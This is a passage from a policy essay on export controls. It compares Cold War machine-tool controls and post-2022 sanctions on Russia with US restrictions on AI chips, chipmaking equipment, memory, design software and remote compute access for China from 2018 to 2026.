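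The evidence that controls were ruining American manufacturers is weaker. The United States' share of world exports in the relevant customs categories, which also include many simpler machines, fell from 7.5 percent in 2002 to 4.3 percent in 2007. If it had kept its 2002 share, it would have exported about $540 million more in 2007. American manufacturers estimated that export controls had cost them $95.8 million in five-axis sales between 2005 and 2008, of which a single company accounted for $65 million. Their estimate averages about $24 million a year, less than a twentieth of the 2007 shortfall.

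James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, blames controls for much greater damage. In *The End of Export Controls*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, he writes that the United States tightened its rules after a Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union machine tools for quieter submarines in the 1980s, and that the tighter rules drove most American machine-tool makers out of business. The export figures for 2002–2007 do not rule this out, since the worst damage could have come earlier, but they suggest the industry had other problems. Watts and colleagues also found a shortage of skilled workers, and even American government customers often preferred foreign machines because they considered them more accurate.

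### Rising limits for computers

Computer controls became outdated in a different way from machine-tool controls because computers kept getting faster. A five-axis machine still has five axes after thirty years, but a speed limit that covers only the most powerful computers today may cover ordinary ones a few years later. Governments then have to raise the limit or license more and more everyday machines. The State Department's *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries* records that the Nixon administration raised the speed limit for computers eligible for a simplified export procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second.

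The United States relaxed its controls much more broadly from early 1994. The House Select Committee that investigated China's acquisition of American technology listed computers, semiconductors and chip-making equipment among the goods affected. American officials had guarded chip-making equipment so closely in 1977. The committee also reported that licensing activity had fallen by more than 55 percent since the 1993 fiscal year.

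Lewis recalls that in the early 2000s the United States tried to restrict China's access to high-performance processors, and that the Commerce Department talked of keeping China "two generations behind". This aim resembles the Bucy task force's idea of protecting lead time, because officials could release older technology while holding back the newest. The aim is hard to test, since Lewis does not say how the department defined a generation or whether it ever turned the phrase into a rule.

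Lewis thinks the effort failed because manufacturers make chips by the billion, buyers can often use older chips in place of the newest, and the restrictions encouraged China to build its own industry. Yet Lewis supports withholding chipmaking equipment, and thinks recent American cooperation with Japan and the Netherlands has set China back by years. This is close to the Bucy task force's position.

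### Machine tools for Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned exports and re-exports of computer numerical control (CNC) machine tools to Russia. Russia was an obvious target for the ban because it had previously imported 70 to 90 percent of its CNC machines, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia acquires European and Chinese machine tools worth $18 billion*.

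China replaced much of the lost supply. Its share of Russia's foreign machine tools rose from 20 percent before the invasion to 62 percent at the end of 2022 and 71 percent in 2024, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Russian machine tool industry*. UNITED24 Media's *Russia talks self-reliance but 98% of its machine tools bought in 2024*, which cites the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, also gives the 71 percent figure, but the two accounts share so many figures that they probably have a common source. The Economic Security Council of Ukraine gives a higher Chinese share of 80 to 90 percent in 2023 and 2024, in a report summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*. German machines, which once had 15 to 20 percent of the Russian market, had nearly disappeared from it by 2024.

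It is harder to tell whether the replacements were as good. Russian companies bought 693,000 machine tools in 2024, and the 71 percent imported from China cost $1.61 billion, or roughly $3,300 each, so most of the Chinese machines must have been small and simple. By contrast, Euromaidan Press reports that Russia acquired at least 57 CNC machines from European firms' subsidiaries in other countries for more than $26.5 million, or about $465,000 each. The overall totals are a poor measure of Russia's supply of the machines that matter most for weapons.

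Western machines still reach Russia, but with more difficulty. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia increases imports of machine tools* quotes Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that tighter sanctions in 2024 made them harder to obtain and led Russia to buy more from China. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, found that shipments of Japanese Tsugami machines through China to Russia grew about 150-fold between 2021 and 2024. In April 2026, VSquare reported that machine tools from a factory in Pleszew, Poland, were still reaching Russia. To test the route, its reporters tried to arrange a delivery through a Turkish intermediary, and they found the sanctions easy to get round.

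Russia is also making more of its own machines. Its output rose from 5,300 in 2020 to 11,360 in 2024, though that was only 1.7 percent of what Russian companies bought. *Russia's machine and tool production growing fast on innovation forced by sanctions* (Aris, 2026) describes rapid growth under state support and wartime demand. Combined imports of machinery, equipment and vehicles fell by 8.7 percent in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia imports more food, fewer machines as sanctions tighten*. Russia's energy earnings had dropped sharply, so a shortage of money may explain that fall as well as sanctions do.

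Even a Chinese machine tool may depend on a Western or Japanese computer to steer it. In 2009 a model from the German company Siemens was the most widely used controller among five-axis manufacturers, in China as elsewhere, although several Chinese companies already made their own. StateWatch, a Ukrainian organisation, reported in 2026 that Chinese factories were still installing German and Japanese controllers in machines that then went to Russia as Chinese products. Siemens and its Japanese competitor Fanuc had shown little willingness to cut their sales to China, one of the world's largest markets for machine tools.

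## Why the United States chose to control computation

When the United States returned to technology controls in 2018, it began with individual Chinese companies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts how the first Trump administration stopped the telecommunications firm ZTE from buying American products because ZTE had broken sanctions on Iran and North Korea. The administration then cut off Huawei, a much more important telecommunications company, from American chips and other technology. It did this to keep Huawei's equipment out of the world's new 5G mobile networks. By October 2022, American officials were withholding chips because of what China as a whole could compute with them.

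Some of this concern predated the new policy, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had acted on it by restricting named organisations. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that opened the new policy, tightened controls on 28 Chinese organisations that BIS had put on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. BIS had listed four of them in 2015 because it linked them to supercomputers that it believed China used in nuclear explosive work. In 2019 it listed five more for their military ties and their part in building exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations a second.

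BIS justified the wider approach by citing military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian industry and its defence sector. Existing controls on use generally applied only when Americans knew that their work would contribute to a forbidden programme, and military-civil fusion made this harder to know. BIS therefore required a licence for Americans to support the production of the most advanced chips in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. It also adopted a presumption of denial for most applications to export the newly controlled items there. The Bucy task force had distrusted buyers' promises for much the same reason.

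### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before the rule took effect, Sullivan (2022) announced a new aim for export controls in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", needing to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which store data.

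This change matters most for older products. Officials who want to stay two generations ahead can release a chip once American firms have made two better generations, so the limit rises over time, as CoCom's limits on computers did. Officials who want the largest possible lead don't have that reason to raise the limit, and may keep withholding a chip even after American customers stop buying it. Sullivan later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that for decades American policy had treated China as a copycat, a few steps behind and dependent on Western technology. The sliding scale would have been fairly safe if that had been true.

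Sullivan argued for concentrating on computing because he thought a few technologies would matter far more than the rest. He suggested, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that 80 percent of American success might depend on 20 percent of technologies. He picked out three families, computing, biotechnology and clean energy, and called them "force multipliers" because they speed up progress in other fields. Cold War planners had applied the term to superior weapons. Sullivan's version gives a reason to want the largest possible lead, since a country that is ahead in computing can use it to get further ahead elsewhere.

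The Biden administration combined this aim with Sullivan's promise of a "small yard" and a "high fence". *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, on a "scalpel approach" that would spare ordinary trade. Like the older term "economic defense", these phrases assured allies and companies that Washington did not intend to weaken a rival's whole economy.

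Export controls are hard to keep narrow when the technology they cover is useful for almost everything. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives three reasons why CoCom's controls spread: the Soviet economy mixed civilian and military work, Washington began to use controls for other foreign-policy purposes, and American politicians competed to look tough. The first reason closely resembles BIS's argument about military-civil fusion. If officials cannot tell civilian from military buyers, they have grounds to restrict any product that a military buyer would want.

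Sullivan also said that controls could be used more aggressively, as a "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. He claimed that allied restrictions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers in military equipment. This was an odd example for a speech about advanced chips because, if accurate, it shows that modern weapons need chips, but the ones Russia was short of were simple enough to run a dishwasher.

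### What AI adds to a country's power

Official statements and academic work together supply an argument with five premises:

1. AI will shape military and economic power.
2. AI becomes more capable as its developers use more compute.
3. Large amounts of compute require advanced chips.
4. Very few firms can make these chips, or the machines that produce them.
5. Governments can make those firms refuse to sell.

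If any of the premises is false, controlling chips will achieve much less than its supporters hope.

In October 2022, BIS gave several examples to support the military half of the first premise. It said China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It said China was also using it to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to watch its own citizens. Some of these concerns have little to do with AI. American delegates to CoCom had raised the concerns about nuclear weapons and missiles in 1968, and simulating a nuclear explosion still takes a great deal of ordinary calculation.

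By November 2026 the emphasis had moved to AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that large amounts of computing power could train and run models that support military and intelligence work. It cited cyber-espionage, disinformation, the theft of algorithms and the development of more effective weapons. It called the restrictions on remote access a "logical extension" of the existing controls on buying chips.

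The economic half of the premise appears more in speeches than in the rules. Sullivan called computing a new source of economic growth, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its rules by national security and foreign policy. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first rule, repeated that the purpose was to limit China's military modernisation. The 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS would have had little reason to make this exception if it had wanted to hold back the Chinese economy in general.

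### Why compute matters

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for the importance of compute. Their main subject was how governments could regulate AI, and they did not set out to defend controls on China. They report that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. Developers paid for the extra compute because it reliably produced better models.

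Researchers describe the relationship with scaling laws. They train models of different sizes and measure each one's error, for example in predicting the next word of a text. If the amount of data and the size of the model grow suitably along with compute, the error roughly follows a power law:

L = k / C^a

Here L is the error, C is the compute used in training, and k and a are constants that depend on the type of model. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore divides the error by 10^a. If a were 0.05, a developer with ten times as much compute would have about 11 percent less error, and one with a hundred times as much would have about 21 percent less.

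Export controls would have to create a very large gap in compute to produce a clear gap in error. The practical effects are harder to predict because, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, scaling laws predict training error better than performance on particular tasks. A model may improve at a task suddenly, though some researchers think the suddenness is partly an effect of marking answers as simply right or wrong.

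Compute also limits how widely a country can use AI. Nvidia estimated that running trained models made up 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning work, and Amazon's cloud business put the figure at 90 percent. Controls on compute could make it hard for China to offer a large model to hundreds of millions of people, but they are much less likely to stop a military laboratory from running a single copy, which may need only a few dozen chips.

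Sastry and colleagues focus on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, and admit that this tilts their analysis towards the importance of compute. They also point out that small, specialised systems can be impressive, including for military purposes. This is a problem for some of the examples BIS gave in 2022, because a system that recognises or jams radar signals may need far less compute than a leading chatbot.

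### Why the chips have to be advanced

BIS argued in 2022 that chips with smaller features work faster, store more and calculate more efficiently. It said one new transistor design would make chips 50 percent faster than an older type and would resist radiation, which is useful in satellites. But a buyer can make up for some of the difference by using more of the older chips.

The compute used in AI training grew 350-millionfold over 13 years, mostly because developers spent more money and connected more chips. The computing power that a dollar buys in GPUs doubled every two to two and a half years, which accounts for only a factor of roughly 40 to 90.

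A government with enough money could still build large-scale AI with inferior chips, but it would be slower and more expensive. Sastry and colleagues calculate that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw over 25 megawatts, before counting cooling, storage and networking. If an older chip needed three times as much electricity for each operation, the same work would take over 75 megawatts and require more buildings and more links between chips. How much a lack of advanced chips hinders a rival therefore depends on how much it is prepared to spend.

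### Few suppliers, and how to make them refuse

The evidence for concentration is much stronger. In 2020, TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung had the rest. Only ASML makes EUV lithography machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs. By contrast, dozens of manufacturers made five-axis machine tools by 2009.

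Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how governments can use suppliers like these. They argue that global networks tend to centralise because businesses join the network that already has the most users, or deal with the firm that has learned most from earlier work. A few hubs end up with most of the connections. Businesses make these choices to save money, but in doing so they give power to any government that controls a hub. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

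Farrell and Newman write that a government can use a hub to collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions suited to the task. The United States and its allies together had the necessary authority and institutions in international bank messaging. On the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies, but had no institutions for ordering them to cut off another country.

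Their detailed cases were finance and the internet, and they mentioned supply chains only as a likely further example. They excluded ordinary commodities with many suppliers, and machine tools had come much closer to that description by the end of the Cold War. Advanced chips fit the theory better, but TSMC and ASML are foreign companies over which Washington has no direct authority. BIS imposed the 2022 controls on its own and said it would replace them with multilateral controls if other governments agreed. For the fifth premise to hold, the United States had to persuade those governments or find a legal basis for controlling their companies' products.

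A chokepoint may also disappear. The political scientists Keohane and Nye expected one-sided dependence to shrink as others filled the gaps in a network. Farrell and Newman disagree, but they claim only that networks resist change in the short to medium term. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that export controls have to work for much longer than this, while the target looks for substitutes and allies lose patience. Other countries can also use chokepoints against the United States. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, an essay prompted by Washington's June 2025 "framework deal" with China, argues that this is now happening.

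In 2022 BIS restricted chipmaking equipment along with chips because it did not want to rely on Chinese factories staying behind. It said that China's ability to make advanced chips for itself would be contrary to American national security.

### Chips and the Bucy doctrine

The 1976 Bucy report would have supported the restrictions on equipment, since a lithography machine is a good example of keystone equipment. But an AI chip is a finished product, and the task force wanted to lift controls on most finished products. A buyer cannot easily learn how to make a chip by studying one.

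The Bucy task force kept an exception for products that themselves had significant military uses, and the United States restricts AI chips on the same ground. The exception was easier to apply in 1976, when officials could think of a missile component or a military radar. An AI chip may help design a warhead in one data centre and recommend videos in another, and officials cannot tell its use from the chip itself.

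The task force generally advised freeing products from control, but it treated computers somewhat differently. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it thought that even their widespread commercial use deserved control, because experience with them would increase the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. Its thinking was therefore closer to the reasoning of 2022 than its general advice suggests. A large group of AI chips can also arguably be called a means of production. It turns data into trained models, and, as with a milling machine, its owner can keep producing new ones for as long as the chips work.

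The two doctrines clearly differ on how long a lead can last. The task force was willing to release technologies that improved in small steps once a follower had nearly caught up, and chips have mostly improved this way. Sullivan's aim makes sense only if even a temporary lead in computing brings large enough benefits elsewhere.

### Algorithms and talent

Some people think that ideas and the people who have them matter more than chips. For example, the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, got much better results than other researchers with about the same amount of data and compute. If China's researchers find better methods, they can do more with the chips they have, as the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for doing. Export controls cannot keep a published idea from reaching other countries.

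One reply is that better algorithms make compute more valuable. Sastry and colleagues note that better designs gain more from each increase in compute, and that researchers with more chips can test more ideas. If a rival published a breakthrough, it would then help whoever had the most chips. The reply is weaker if the rival keeps its methods secret.

Another reply is that governments can control chips more easily than ideas. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI by how easily governments can detect them, keep others from using them and measure them, and by how concentrated their supply is:

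| Input | Detect | Exclude others | Measure | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ratings are judgements, but the contrast between chips and algorithms is convincing. Two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time, whereas any number of people can use the same algorithm. In the 1970s the United States tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

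The table shows what governments can control, not what makes a country powerful. Talent could matter more than compute and still be poorly suited to export controls. Sullivan called attracting foreign scientists "America's superpower" and proposed easing immigration to take advantage of it.

### Adoption, energy and factories

A country that uses a slightly inferior AI model well across thousands of factories and military units may also gain more than a rival whose best model stays in the laboratory. The Soviet Union obtained a good deal of Western technology, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that its economy was too inefficient to absorb and spread it, and that this was perhaps the main reason it fell behind. Chinese firms are much better at absorbing and spreading technology.

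Compute still matters on this view, because running models for many users takes far more of it than running a single copy. But most users do not need the newest model, and a country can serve many of them with older chips. Chip controls can make adoption more expensive, but they do not affect whether managers and officers know what to do with the technology, which is the part the Soviet Union got wrong.

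Energy is also a constraint on AI, because data centres need large, steady supplies of electricity, and new power stations and transmission lines can take years to build. China generates more electricity than any other country, so it may be able to run many inefficient chips while American companies wait for a connection to the grid. This is a serious objection to the premise that AI needs advanced chips, since cheap power makes up for the inefficiency of older ones. But China would still need chips, and the United States can try to stop it from buying Nvidia's processors, though not from building power stations.

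The oldest rival theory is that wars depend on factories. Armies in a long war use up shells, missiles, drones and vehicles, and even perfect targeting software is of little help once there is nothing left to fire. Russia's large purchases of machine tools since 2022 suggest that its government recognizes the importance of factories, as the State Department did in 1951.

In the 1950s, NATO relied on quality to offset quantity, and supporters of chip controls can make the same argument about AI. Better models might also help engineers design weapons that are cheaper to produce. Nobody has tested either forecast in a long war between great powers. A more practical argument is that the United States has little chance of denying China the means of mass production, because China already has an enormous manufacturing industry and makes many of its own machine tools. That is a good reason to control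 something else, but it does not show that computing would decide such a war.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Others who object to the controls agree that chips are a source of power and conclude that the United States should sell them. In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed a ban on selling China the H20, a less powerful Nvidia AI chip. Quartz reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC the H20 was only the "fourth best", and that he wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build so that China would keep buying. He said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that goes with them (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*).

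The idea is more sensible than Lutnick's wording suggests. Developers write programs for a particular kind of chip and lose time and money if they switch. Nvidia's sales also take sales from Huawei, which leaves Huawei with less revenue and fewer customers to learn from. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wanted to take market share from Huawei for this reason, though *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that he opposed selling the newest products. Continued sales also preserve the government's ability to threaten a cutoff. Farrell and Newman's theory supports this point, since a hub gives a government power only while others depend on it.

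Selling AI chips while withholding the equipment to make them is a consistent policy, and the Bucy task force would probably have recognised it. The Soviet Union bought foreign machines in order to stop needing them, but that is a stronger argument against selling production equipment than against selling chips. A machine tool can make parts for another machine tool, and a lithography machine can make chips for years, while a buyer of AI chips has to keep buying them.

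The drawback of selling the chips is that China gains computing power. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. Lutnick's plan more or less guaranteed this, because China would have little reason to buy an American chip worse than its own. The policy exchanges a definite gain in Chinese computing power now for possible influence later.

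It also needs China's cooperation. OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that senior Chinese leaders found the "addicted" remark insulting and that the government stepped up its efforts to replace foreign chips. Those efforts had begun years earlier, and a government already trying to end its dependence can limit its companies' purchases whenever it thinks the danger outweighs the benefit.

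American policy now contains both theories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register include a promise that production for China will not take foundry capacity from American customers. In its November announcement on remote access, the bureau said that the United States was also committed to promoting global adoption of American technology.

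## What the American chip rules restrict, 2018 to 2026

In January 2026, the United States agreed to consider exports of some chips to China case by case, as exceptions to restrictions that had grown for eight years. It had first cut off particular Chinese companies, then restricted the most powerful chips, the machines that make them, and the memory and software that chipmakers need. Finally, it restricted the use of chips that never enter China. BIS usually added a restriction because Chinese buyers had found a way around the previous one, or because it expected them to.

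### Named companies

In April 2018 BIS barred ZTE for seven years from receiving any goods or technology covered by American export rules. ZTE had admitted to illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and BIS imposed the ban after concluding that the company had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. ZTE could not make its phones and network equipment without American chips, and within a month it had stopped most of its business. BIS lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine, $400 million in escrow and new management.

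That October, BIS put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed maker of memory chips, on the Entity List. American prosecutors accused the company of using trade secrets stolen from the American chipmaker Micron, though a federal judge acquitted it in 2024. BIS said it listed Jinhua because it feared the company's output would drive American suppliers of memory for military systems out of business. Jinhua lost the means of making chips, rather than a supply of them as ZTE had. It was still equipping its first factory when American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and its plans for mass production stalled.

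The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2022 that, to list an organisation, the government needs "specific and articulable facts" linking it to activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. The decision is made by a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

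BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in May 2019. The listing stopped American firms from selling to Huawei without a licence, but Huawei also designed its own chips and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. BIS closed that route in 2020 by extending its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools.

BIS added SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the Entity List in December 2020. It adopted a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below, and considered other applications case by case. The word "uniquely" excluded many machines from that presumption, because factories can use them to make both older and newer chips.

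Listing also restricts only organisations that officials have identified. In 2015 BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology, which had built the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers with American processors and circuit boards. Other Chinese organisations could still buy such parts, and in 2021 BIS was adding more to the list, including the chip designer Phytium.

### Finished chips

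In October 2022 BIS began restricting chips based on their capabilities, regardless of who in China was buying them. It added entries to the control list for AI chips above certain performance levels and for the computers and circuit boards that contained them. The rule also covered powerful chips listed elsewhere, for example because they had encryption features.

A limit on each chip does not stop a buyer from building a very powerful computer out of many weaker chips. BIS therefore added a control on use, which required exporters to get a licence for certain less powerful chips and other computer equipment if they knew the items would go into a supercomputer in China or be used to install, maintain or repair one.

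A Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and ask a foreign foundry to make it. If the company had created the design with certain American software, BIS required a licence to send it out of China, even though the technology was Chinese.

The October 2022 rule left two large gaps. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits and sold them to Chinese customers, and buyers in most other countries could get the restricted chips without a licence and pass them on. In January 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to Macau to address the second gap. In October 2023 it revised the limits and extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, including those under American arms embargoes. It also began to require licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed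 country, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

But a Singaporean company could still buy the chips for a data centre and rent them to Chinese customers.

### Chipmaking machines and their upkeep

ASML has never shipped an EUV lithography machine to China. Since 2019, under pressure from Washington, the Dutch government has withheld the required export licence. Chinese factories could still buy DUV machines and most other chipmaking equipment, unless BIS had listed the factory's owner.

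The October 2022 rule restricted chipmaking in several ways. BIS listed machines that needed a licence for export to China, mostly ones for depositing very thin layers of metal and other materials. It also required a licence for any item under its rules, however ordinary, if the seller knew it would help make advanced chips at a Chinese factory. A list alone would have let such a factory keep buying American spare parts, pumps and chemicals. BIS separately controlled goods that would help Chinese companies build their own chipmaking machines.

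Export controls normally apply to goods and technical data, but BIS also restricted what Americans could do. Without a licence, American citizens, residents and companies could not ship equipment to an advanced Chinese chip factory, help others ship it, or service it there, even if the equipment was foreign-made and outside American export rules. An American engineer could therefore break the rule by repairing a Japanese machine at such a factory in Shanghai.

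BIS put the equipment list into force on 7 October 2022, the day it released the rule. The limits on Americans' work took effect on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October. BIS expected the chip controls to bring 1,600 extra licence applications a year, compared with 50 for the equipment list. AI chips have many more buyers than the machines, which only a small number of factories buy.

BIS was also much stricter about maintaining machines than about maintaining chips. Sellers could generally repair lawfully exported AI chips and update their software without a new licence, but they had no similar exception for the listed machines.

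Comments in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) illustrate how technical faults in the first list's wording could make a control too broad or too narrow. One entry for machines that deposit tungsten would have covered equipment that factories had used for more than two decades to make much older kinds of chip. An entry for cobalt-plating machines left out another plating method that could do the same job. BIS made the tungsten entry more specific and added the missing method.

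The same rule, which mostly took effect in November 2023, restricted more types of machine and covered Macau and all countries under American arms embargoes. The newly restricted machines included some of the more precise DUV lithography machines, which can partly replace EUV machines.

BIS also relaxed its limits on Americans supporting advanced chip production in China, making it easier for them to work for companies based in the United States and closely allied countries. One commenter had pointed out that no allied government had told its citizens that such support could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction. The limits had never applied to Dutch or Japanese engineers, so the second Trump administration had to negotiate with their governments over maintenance in Chinese plants, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts.

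Chinese companies could also try to hide who wanted a machine or a repair. In December 2024 BIS published eight new "red flags", warning signs that a seller must investigate before it goes ahead. Several describe ways round the earlier controls:

- A factory that makes only older chips orders a machine designed for advanced ones.
- A customer asks for maintenance on a machine that somebody has altered, since its export, for more advanced work.
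- A new customer has the same senior engineers as a company on the Entity List, or wants equipment designed for one.
- A factory that makes older chips is physically connected to a building that makes advanced ones.

In the last case, a seller must treat both buildings as one advanced factory unless it can demonstrate otherwise.

### Memory, software and foundries

By 2024 a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips might design its own, have a Chinese foundry make the processor and import the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes Chinese AI chips as reliant on imported HBM. BIS therefore began to require a licence for HBM bound for China, Macau and other embargoed countries, and set the limit low enough to cover every type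 then in production.

The HBM control applies only to memory exported separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, whether the package needs a licence depends on its overall performance. Otherwise, a chip that BIS considered harmless might have needed a licence just because of its memory.

BIS also tried to stop China from making HBM itself. It had defined advanced memory factories by the spacing of the features on their chips, but a manufacturer could stay outside that definition and still fit much more memory into the same area by stacking layers, as HBM makers do. BIS replaced the test with measures of memory density and memory cell size. It said the change was meant to prevent future workarounds and not to affect more factories immediately.

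It also listed etching machines used to make the vertical connections through a stack of memory chips. One type cuts deep, narrow holes in the silicon, and another removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the connections. The entry for hole-cutting machines covers only those that cut quickly and evenly enough for mass production. A slower machine could still make a few stacks in a laboratory, but it would be of little use for supplying thousands of AI chips.

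Software was harder to withhold, because a Chinese company might already have it. Chip designers use specialised programs to lay out and test billions of transistors, and often need a new key from the supplier to keep using them. In December 2024 BIS stated that a key needs a licence whenever the program or machine it unlocks needs one. If BIS puts a company on the Entity List, an American supplier therefore needs a licence to renew the company's access, even to a program it sold years earlier. BIS also clarified that sellers need a licence to supply design software if they know the customer will use it for advanced chips that will be made in China. The control on keys works best for programs that expire, and does little about pirated copies or copies that run indefinitely.

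A Chinese designer might still get a foreign foundry to make an AI chip by misdescribing it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* set out checks for foundries and chip-packaging companies. According to Morrison Foerster, these firms must presume that certain advanced chips from designers without approved or authorised status are restricted data-centre chips, unless they rebut the presumption in one of the permitted ways. The November 2026 rule removed some of those ways for designers in countries where AI chips need a licence.

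### Access to computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it could not buy. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule narrows this position without abandoning it.

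The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the chip itself subject to a licence requirement when the seller knows that the data centre receiving it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. BIS still did not treat renting out a chip as an export. It says it will consider licence applications case by case.

American export rules count a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", even if the item does not move. The rules can therefore apply to a data centre that signs up Chinese customers after its chips have arrived. Its owner or operator needs a licence to begin supplying restricted customers on a large scale, and centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to obtain one. Morrison Foerster says BIS made contestable claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements.

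BIS also adds together the computing power of data centres that share their resources and work as a unit, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Operators, exporters and foundries have to investigate whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

The rule also requires a licence for physical shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers in these countries will divert chips, and it can add more countries to the list. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS also threatened import restrictions and wider licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

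The data-centre control exempts commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese shopping or social media company can still rent large numbers of chips abroad to run them. But the same chips can also train a general AI model. Someone has to check what the customer is running, much as Western computer companies once had to check how their communist customers used large machines. The check is harder in some ways now, because the customer can change the program in seconds from another country.

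John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. The rule narrows the largest loophole, but Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts of computing power, or larger amounts with a licence. BIS also wrote the rule for overseas data centres. The licence requirement applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States appears to fall outside it.

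The controls also largely do not cover trained AI models. In the same rule, BIS removed a special export classification for model weights, the numbers that training produces. That classification came from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

### Chipmaking equipment and machine tools

The equipment rules resemble CoCom's controls on machine tools. In both cases, officials withhold a machine because of what its owner could make with it. CoCom's metalworking schedule listed machines by size, precision or a special purpose such as milling aircraft skins, while BIS selects chipmaking machines by the materials they handle and the shapes they can produce. Like CoCom, BIS also controls spare parts, without which the machines eventually stop working.

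Machine tools have a much wider range of uses than chipmaking machines. A five-axis milling machine can make a submarine propeller or a mould for shoe soles, while a machine that deposits cobalt inside tiny trenches is useful for little except chips. Chipmaking machines are therefore easier to recognise as strategic. It is still difficult to tell which of their products are strategic, because a factory can use the same machine to make chips for phones and for military computers.

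A country can use imported machine tools to build up its own machine-tool industry, but it cannot use a lithography machine to make another one. To build its own lithography machines, China needs separate suppliers of lenses, lasers, vacuum chambers and many other parts, and BIS has tried to hold those suppliers back too. In December 2024 it clarified that its control on American parts used to build chipmaking machines applies even if the part first goes into a foreign component, and it extended the control to more kinds of equipment.

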